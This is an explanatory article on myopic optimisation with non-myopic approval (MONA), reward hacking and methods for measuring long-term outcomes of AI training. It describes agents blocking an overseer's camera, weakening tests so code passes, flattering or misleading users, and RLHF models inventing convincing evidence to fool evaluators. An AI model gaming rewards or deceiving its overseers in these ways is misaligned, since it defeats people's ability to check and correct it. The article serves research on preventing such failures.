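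The horizon here is a sharp cut-off, unlike a discount factor. For horizons longer than one step, the paper describes the method in two slightly different ways. Its formula adds the approval once, at the end of the horizon, but its implementation notes describe adding it to the reward before planning. If every step's reward includes the approval, which is a forecast, a longer horizon also counts the same future several times, as happens when an agent adds up a far-sighted trainer's scores. The sweep over horizons may then mix the effect of planning further ahead with the effect of this repeated counting. The danger of reward hacking doesn't depend on this, because an agent that maximises the measured reward over the full episode blocks the camera even without any approval.

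A neural-network version gave the same contrast between the two extremes. The researchers also started a network from a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from discovering one. The published curve is the best of three runs, though the others looked similar.

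### Why outcome-based approval brings hacking back

An overseer's forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but when Farquhar and colleagues checked them against outcomes in the loan task, the hack returned. Training was still myopic, but after the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the episode, and its final reward became the approval for that first step.

This happens because the approval now depends on what happens after the action. In the diagram, a path therefore runs from the action, through later states, to a score used to train the agent. The agent can't set things up for its future self, which no longer takes part, but it can influence the frozen model, which does. The final reward favoured decisions that the designers had ruled out, and the agent learned to bring them about through the frozen model.

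Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possibilities, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | errors in that prediction, but many good plans get no approval |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | actions that only seem useful |
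| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | hacks the predictor foresees but doesn't report as unwanted |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | hacks the overseer can be nudged into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | most hacks that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | everything ordinary training rewards |

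They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than devising and carrying it out. The third shows that better forecasts aren't always safer. Traders in a market on the measured reward profit by predicting it correctly, and they have no reason to mention that the agent will get it by cheating.

To decide whether to approve an action, the overseer may still spend thousands of hours on research or ask the agent for an explanation, as long as the judgement depends on whether the plan seems good and not on what happened when the agent tried it.

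### The dispute over myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-sighted training. He accepted that designers could train agents this way but doubted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Ngo's first argument is that myopic training makes the supervisor's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary training, the supervisor can give it 0 points now and score it when the reply arrives, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. With myopic training, the supervisor has to know at once whether the email was a good idea. For AlphaGo, people only had to define winning. Myopic training would have required a supervisor who already understood the moves well enough to judge each one and train a program of that strength. Ngo thought this would have delayed the project by years or decades.

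He also argued that myopic training doesn't have to produce an agent that thinks short-sightedly. If the approval for an action reflects its long-term value, an agent can predict the approval by working out the long-term consequences, so training may reinforce exactly the kind of planning that designers hoped to avoid. He showed that any approval function M is also the best achievable return for some ordinary reward:

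$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

A far-sighted agent trained on R ends up with the same best actions as a short-sighted one trained on M.

In the coding example, suppose the overseer gives 3 points to every step of the fix and 0 to the first three steps of the tampering plan, but is fooled when the weakened tests pass and gives the last step 5. With γ = 1, the converted reward R is 0, 0, −5 and 5 for tampering, which totals 0, and 0, 0, 0 and 3 for the fix, which totals 3. Far-sighted training on R therefore favors the fix, as MONA does. The 5-point deduction keeps the overseer's later mistake from reinforcing the earlier steps. An ordinary reward has no such deduction, so the equivalence doesn't make ordinary rewards as safe as approval. The conversion also isn't a practical alternative, because designers need the approval for every action that could follow to compute R, and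 the agent then has to solve a credit-assignment problem that training directly on approval avoids.

Ngo's third argument is that a good forecast can expose the supervisor to manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor who predicts the rest of the book to judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller. If the agent's plan includes persuasive propaganda, a sufficiently detailed prediction includes it too, and may sway the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would be safer but couldn't guide detailed work. For example, a supervisor who wants a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

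Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with much of this. He accepted that approval is a serious handicap when people can specify the reward correctly, and that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking. But he argued that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. In a well-known example of a flawed reward, a boat-racing program went round in circles because doing so earned points. Shah argued that a person approving individual actions would never have approved of circling. He also pointed out that someone has to make long-term forecasts anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action.

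Ngo answered that a person who notices bad behaviour can also correct a reward. He questioned what makes an error small. One flaw in how a supervisor predicts outcomes can distort the approval of many actions, and a series of approved steps can then lead to a dangerous outcome.

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that they differed on whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought people could, since they mostly rely on habits and learned rules. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. Ngo thought that an agent able to find new strategies would need a supervisor who looks at outcomes, and that the supervisor would then face the same problems as a reward designer.

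The coding experiment supports Shah on one point. The same flawed test ratings did a lot of harm when training added the scores up, but no visible harm when each step was trained on its own score. The overseer's job was easy, though, because varied, correct tests are obviously useful. The experiment doesn't show how well MONA would do where good actions are hard to recognise, the case that worried Ngo. It also didn't examine how the trained models reason.

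### Foresight and hindsight fail in different places

MONA and *RLHS* address different failures, so MONA's advice to keep outcomes away from the judge need not contradict the *RLHS* finding that showing the judge simulated outcomes made chatbots more honest.

The shop assistant's false promise of 8K resolution was a single-step hack, and the customer's immediate rating was a kind of foresight approval. MONA can't help here because the assistant already learns only from the score for that conversation. A rating given in hindsight would reflect that the promise was false.

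With the weakened tests, the roles are reversed. A reviewer who approves each step in advance has no reason to reward weakening the tests, but one who waits sees them all pass and may give the whole plan a high score, because the agent has corrupted the evidence that hindsight relies on.

The risk of reward hacking therefore depends on whether the agent can make a bad outcome look good. The chatbot can't change what the simulated television does, but it does influence what the customer buys, much as the loan agent influenced the frozen model. In the shop, this influence is harmless as long as the outcome score matches the customer's interests. In the loan task, the outcome score favoured the wrong decisions, so the agent could hack it by influencing the frozen model.

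Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is the safer choice for future systems with superhuman abilities, and that other methods should deal with single-step hacks. One family of such methods is scalable oversight, which gives human judges better tools, including help from AI. This plan relies on single-step hacks staying easier to detect than multi-step ones. That assumption can fail even with small models, as when the misled customers at first rated the dishonest adviser as highly as the honest one.

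As a compromise for agents that operate a computer, Shah has suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. That would prevent many simple mistakes while still hiding the later results of a long plan.

### Costs and limits

MONA's protection against reward hacking depends partly on the choice of step size. If one step is a whole software project, nearly every hack fits in a single step, and MONA prevents almost none of them. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. Even their coding task allowed a single-step hack, in which the program recognises each test and returns the expected answer, but the penalty for long code outweighed the reward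 gained.

MONA doesn't guarantee protection against multi-step hacks either. The first step of a hack might look good for other reasons, and the agent could then exploit the position it reaches. A model might pursue a hack because of goals it acquired elsewhere in training, even though MONA doesn't reinforce the hack. A longer horizon can also lower the return, as at the fork described earlier. The paper constructs a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

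The loss in performance is harder to measure. MONA rules out incomprehensible strategies, both harmful and brilliant, so an agent trained with it would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's surprising move. The agent also gets a lower measured reward almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward. A developer who can't detect reward hacking sees only that MONA scores worse, and has little reason to choose it.

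For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still find most hacks and correct the reward. They made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be intolerable. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

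One of their experiments couldn't show whether MONA prevents reward hacking, because ordinary training didn't produce the expected hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more highly than the other in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

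### Replacing the perfect overseer

The camera experiments used an overseer computed from the right answer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace it with one that learns from examples. He first checked the original comparison using the MONA team's released results, without new training runs. With ordinary training, the neural-network agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

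For the new overseer, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. The overseer's approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps loses 0.5 points, so this return is consistent with an agent that mostly ran out of time.

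The lack of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that can't push one box into the hole can hardly block the camera and push in two. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

The learned overseer also loses part of MONA's appeal. MONA was meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise, but someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier. A closer test of MONA would train the overseer only on people's judgements of which actions seem useful, with no information about how any episode ended.

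## How to test whether a short horizon caused misalignment

To show that a short horizon caused bad behaviour, researchers have to change the horizon and nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on user ratings but also changed several other things, so researchers can't tell from the update alone how much the ratings contributed to the flattery that followed, or whether it mattered that users gave them so early.

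### Changing one horizon at a time

Researchers train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same judge and budget, and vary only one horizon between copies. They then score each copy on an outcome measured over the full evaluation horizon. They can't use this outcome to train the copies or to decide when to stop training, because it would then become part of the feedback they are testing.

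Researchers vary the optimisation horizon by keeping the rewards the same and changing γ or the number of later steps that count, as in the maze experiments with human trainers and the camera experiments with MONA. They vary the judgement horizon by asking one judge the same question before and after the consequences appear, much as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping advisers. They vary feedback spacing by collecting a score for every step and giving the algorithm either the separate scores or only the total. This last comparison requires γ = 1, because at a lower γ, moving a reward to the end of the episode also changes its weight.

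"The same budget" could mean the same number of scores for every copy or the same amount of money, and a late score usually costs more than an early one. Giving every copy the same number of scores shows how the horizon affects behaviour. A designer deciding which arrangement to buy would spend the same amount on each copy instead, and that comparison may favour a different arrangement.

### What a horizon effect looks like

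In the patch-or-fix example, two agents start by patching half the time. One trains only on immediate scores and the other on all later reward, without discounting. In the table's hypothetical figures, the short-horizon agent's patching rate rises to 70 and then 90 per cent, while the other agent's falls to 30 and then 10 per cent.

| Stage of training | Short horizon: immediate score | Short horizon: late outcome | Long horizon: immediate score | Long horizon: late outcome |
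|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| End | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Three signs of a horizon effect appear here. The short-horizon agent's immediate score rises while its late outcome falls. That agent ranks first on immediate score but last on late outcome. The gap between the agents' late outcomes grows from 0 to 1.6 with training.

Both agents may improve, but the short-horizon agent may improve less. A before-and-after measurement of that agent alone would then look like success, and only a comparison with the long-horizon agent would show the shortfall.

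Finding the growing gap also requires training for long enough. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, continued training for twice the usual number of steps and compared the training reward with scores from a separate AI judge. The two rose together with no sign of reward hacking up to 2,000 steps, although the judge's score slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. This is a useful check on the reward, but the judge scored the same finished charts, so the comparison does not measure later consequences.

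### Limited scrutiny

A judge may have all the relevant information but not enough time to examine it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs, including more of the wrong ones.

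| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in about as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. The model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

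The judges had the whole answer in front of them, but they needed more time to check it or better tools. Waiting longer to give feedback would not have made a wrong answer easier to spot, even though rising approval with a flat real outcome looks like the first sign of a horizon effect.

The study doesn't isolate time pressure either, because the time limits applied to the people who checked the finished models. One of the reward models for questions had learned from people without a time limit. The programming reward came from a program that ran the two simplest tests, to imitate people's habit of writing few tests.

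Researchers can separate the effects of limited scrutiny and a short judgement horizon by training four copies of the model, one for each combination of conditions. The judge has either little or plenty of time to examine the work, and scores it either before or after its consequences appear. Limited scrutiny was the cause if extra time alone closes the gap in late outcomes, while the short judgement horizon was the cause if only seeing the consequences closes it. In the shop example, a customer could reread the assistant's promise of 8K resolution for an hour without learning whether the television had it.

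### Judge error and undertraining

Some judges consistently prefer the wrong thing, however long they look. To control for this, researchers use a simulated task, keep the short horizon, and replace the judge with a program that computes the exact reward. An agent with γ = 0.5 still patches when its rewards are exact, so the short horizon is enough to cause that failure.

The horizon may have contributed to the problem even if exact rewards remove it. The agent that weakens its project's tests needs both a faulty reward and a horizon long enough for it to exploit that reward. Researchers therefore have to test each horizon with both the faulty and the exact reward, since changing one factor at a time could lead them to identify only one of the two causes.

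Undertraining can distort the comparison in either direction. *h1* (2025) analyses tasks in which a model earns a reward only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes five steps in 59 per cent of attempts, but fifty steps in only 0.5 per cent. If both copies get the same training budget, the one trained on the full task may learn almost nothing, which makes the short-horizon copy look better than it is.

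The simplest check is to score every copy on its own training objective and keep training until that score levels off. Another is to start training on short tasks and then lengthen them. *h1* proves that, in its simplified model, this takes exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length tasks from the start. But a copy trained this way has also had short-horizon feedback, so researchers should report its results alongside the direct comparison.

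Wen and colleagues trained a model with the same algorithm but rewarded it for true correctness, a control that more studies could copy. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The algorithm could evidently learn the task, so the flawed reward caused the original result.

### When an early signal can replace a late one

Waiting for late outcomes is slow, so medical researchers often use an early measurement, called a surrogate, in their place. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which this is safe:

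$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

W is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the early signal and X a person's characteristics before treatment. The formula means that, among people with the same characteristics and early signal, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the late outcome.

Early ratings of the two shopping advisers fail this test badly, because people rated both almost equally at first but fared much worse with the one trained on immediate feedback.

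One signal rarely captures every effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a forecast of the late outcome:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$$

They fit this forecast to older data that include late outcomes. In a new experiment, they compute it for everyone from the early signals and compare the average forecast for the treated group with that for the control group. The difference equals the true late effect under three conditions:

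- The treated and control groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- The early signals together meet Prentice's condition.
- The relationship between early signals and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They hid the later results at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments gave an estimate close to Riverside's true effect over nine years. For average employment, the estimate's standard error was 35 per cent smaller than if they had waited for the nine-year results, because the forecast leaves out random events in people's later lives.

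Researchers could check this only because they already had the late outcomes. They cannot test the three conditions without data that contain both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in earlier studies.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an experiment close to the horizon test described above. It compared customer-targeting rules learned from one to six months of revenue, from a surrogate index, and from actual revenue over 18 months. The rules learned from the index detectably beat the company's existing practice, but those learned directly from early revenue did not. The index rules also gave results similar to those learned from actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that this comparison had little statistical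 power.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve an early signal that usually predicts good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Doctors once treated irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the trial that tested this treatment in 1,498 patients. Those who took one of two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on a placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months.

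*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions, proposed by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the danger in advance. All three apply to chatbot ratings:

- Could the treatment do harm without affecting the signal? A reply can please a user and still contain a dangerous error.
- Could something else explain why the signal and the outcome go together? Users with easy problems may be more satisfied and also do better, whatever the chatbot tells them.
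- Could the treatment move the signal in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Flattery may raise ratings mostly among people who weren't going to act on the advice anyway.

A surrogate that passed an earlier study can still fail in the next one. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, simulate many ways the relationship between surrogate and outcome might have changed since the earlier study, and calculate how often the new treatment would be harmful. The earlier result is fragile if even small changes produce harm.

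Training a model on the signal makes large changes more likely, because training reinforces anything that raises the signal, including behaviour that breaks its link with the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks without leading to purchases. A participant at the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* gave another example. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity but stops it from predicting day-60 activity. Past data therefore can't validate a surrogate for training, so researchers need to measure late outcomes from models trained on that surrogate.

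### Google's advertising experiments

Google found a way to measure late effects separately from immediate ones. Showing more ads immediately brings in more clicks, but people may gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a longer A/B test was not enough because the immediate effect varied with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations could hide the slow change in people's habits.

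They solved this by showing both groups the same advertisements for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had seen during the test.

This design produces no result until the test ends, so they added a second group that also received the new advertisements. Each day they chose a different set of browsers for this group from a large pool that otherwise showed the normal advertisements. Only the first group had long experience of the new advertisements, so comparing the two groups each day showed how habits were changing during the test.

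Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Each study usually took about three months. Google used the results to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have supported showing more. It reported that the cut benefited both users and the business.

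The same design would suit chatbots. Researchers could give two groups different versions for some months, then give everyone the same version and see whether the groups still differed in skills, trust or habits.

The music service Pandora ran a longer test. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how almost 35 million listeners were given different amounts of advertising for 21 months. They were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have suggested, though the short test would have found the right direction. Analyses of Pandora's ordinary records, without random assignment, sometimes got even the direction wrong, suggesting that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions when it increased them.

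### How often early results reverse

Complete reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Public reports may exaggerate how often results reverse, because reversals make better stories.

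The exceptions mostly involve quality. Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more content, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months.

Effects can also grow a lot without reversing. According to the participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily users of social media takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that final size exponentially, a seven-day test measures only about 15 per cent of it.

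Assuming that AI training is equally safe would be risky. Engineers have a reason for each product change they propose, and they test it once, whereas training makes thousands of small changes and keeps whatever raises the score. Those changes also affect the quality of answers, the area where platforms have seen reversals. Companies also tend to stop experiments that have obviously bad early results, so there is less evidence about how those cases develop.

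*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI developers should consider long-term effects on users' thinking, relationships, feelings and independence. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning signs of long-term harm, such as lost skills, into training rewards. Developers who do this will need to test the model on a different long-term outcome, because a model can learn to exploit the one it is trained on.

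### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Training several models to compare their rewards is expensive, and a poor result may come from the reward or from failed training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoid both problems with EPIC, a distance calculated directly from two reward functions. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping:

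$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the extra terms cancel here, apart from a constant at most. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale, a constant or shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. But the random combinations of states may include moves that can't happen in the task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for these moves because its training data didn't include them.

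STARC, a later family of distances, accounts for the task's actual transitions. According to *STARC* (2023), two rewards rank policies similarly if and only if their STARC distance is small. In a simulated task with a known true reward, researchers can use this distance to measure judge error before training anything.

However, these distances can completely miss the effect of a short optimisation horizon. An exact copy of the designers' reward has a distance of 0 from the original, but an agent that learns from it with γ = 0.5 still patches. EPIC and STARC compare rewards for one discount factor at a time, but the problem here comes from the designers and the learning algorithm using different ones.

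Ignoring shaping causes trouble for the same reason. In the earlier example with potentials, undervaluing the half-finished fix changed the reward only by shaping, so the distance remained 0. But an agent that looked one step ahead switched from the fix to the patch.

One possible remedy is to clean up each reward using its own discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a form of STARC that does the cleanup with the value function of a fixed policy, leaving the advantage of each action under that policy. For the agent that patches half the time, the advantages of the patch and the fix swap signs when γ falls from the designers' 1 to 0.5. Scaled to the same size, the two sets are exact opposites, so the distance between them is the maximum possible. STARC's guarantees don't cover comparisons across discount factors, but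 the calculation would at least give a designer a warning before training.

### What a test costs

Suppose 60 per cent of cases turn out well in the long run with one trained model and 55 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.60-0.55)^2}\approx 1{,}530$$

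cases for each model. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. A difference between 60 and 50 per cent takes only about 385 cases per model, and one between 60 and 58 per cent takes about 9,500.

On automated tasks, both models can attempt the same problems, which removes some of the noise. If one model succeeds and the other fails on a quarter of the problems, about 780 problems are enough. The four-copy test for scrutiny requires about 3,100 cases for each copy, or more than 12,000 in all, to detect whether extra time changes the benefit of seeing consequences by 5 points.

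Many real users drop out before the late outcome can be measured. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37 per cent) about a year later. At that rate, a test that needs 1,530 final answers per model has to start with about 4,120 people for each. Even then, the worse model may look better than it is if people who had bad experiences are harder to reach.

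These calculations leave out the variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can end up with different success rates. If those rates typically vary by 3 percentage points, comparing one run per horizon adds a random error of about 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 5-point effect. More test cases can't reduce that error, so researchers have to repeat the training several times at each horizon.
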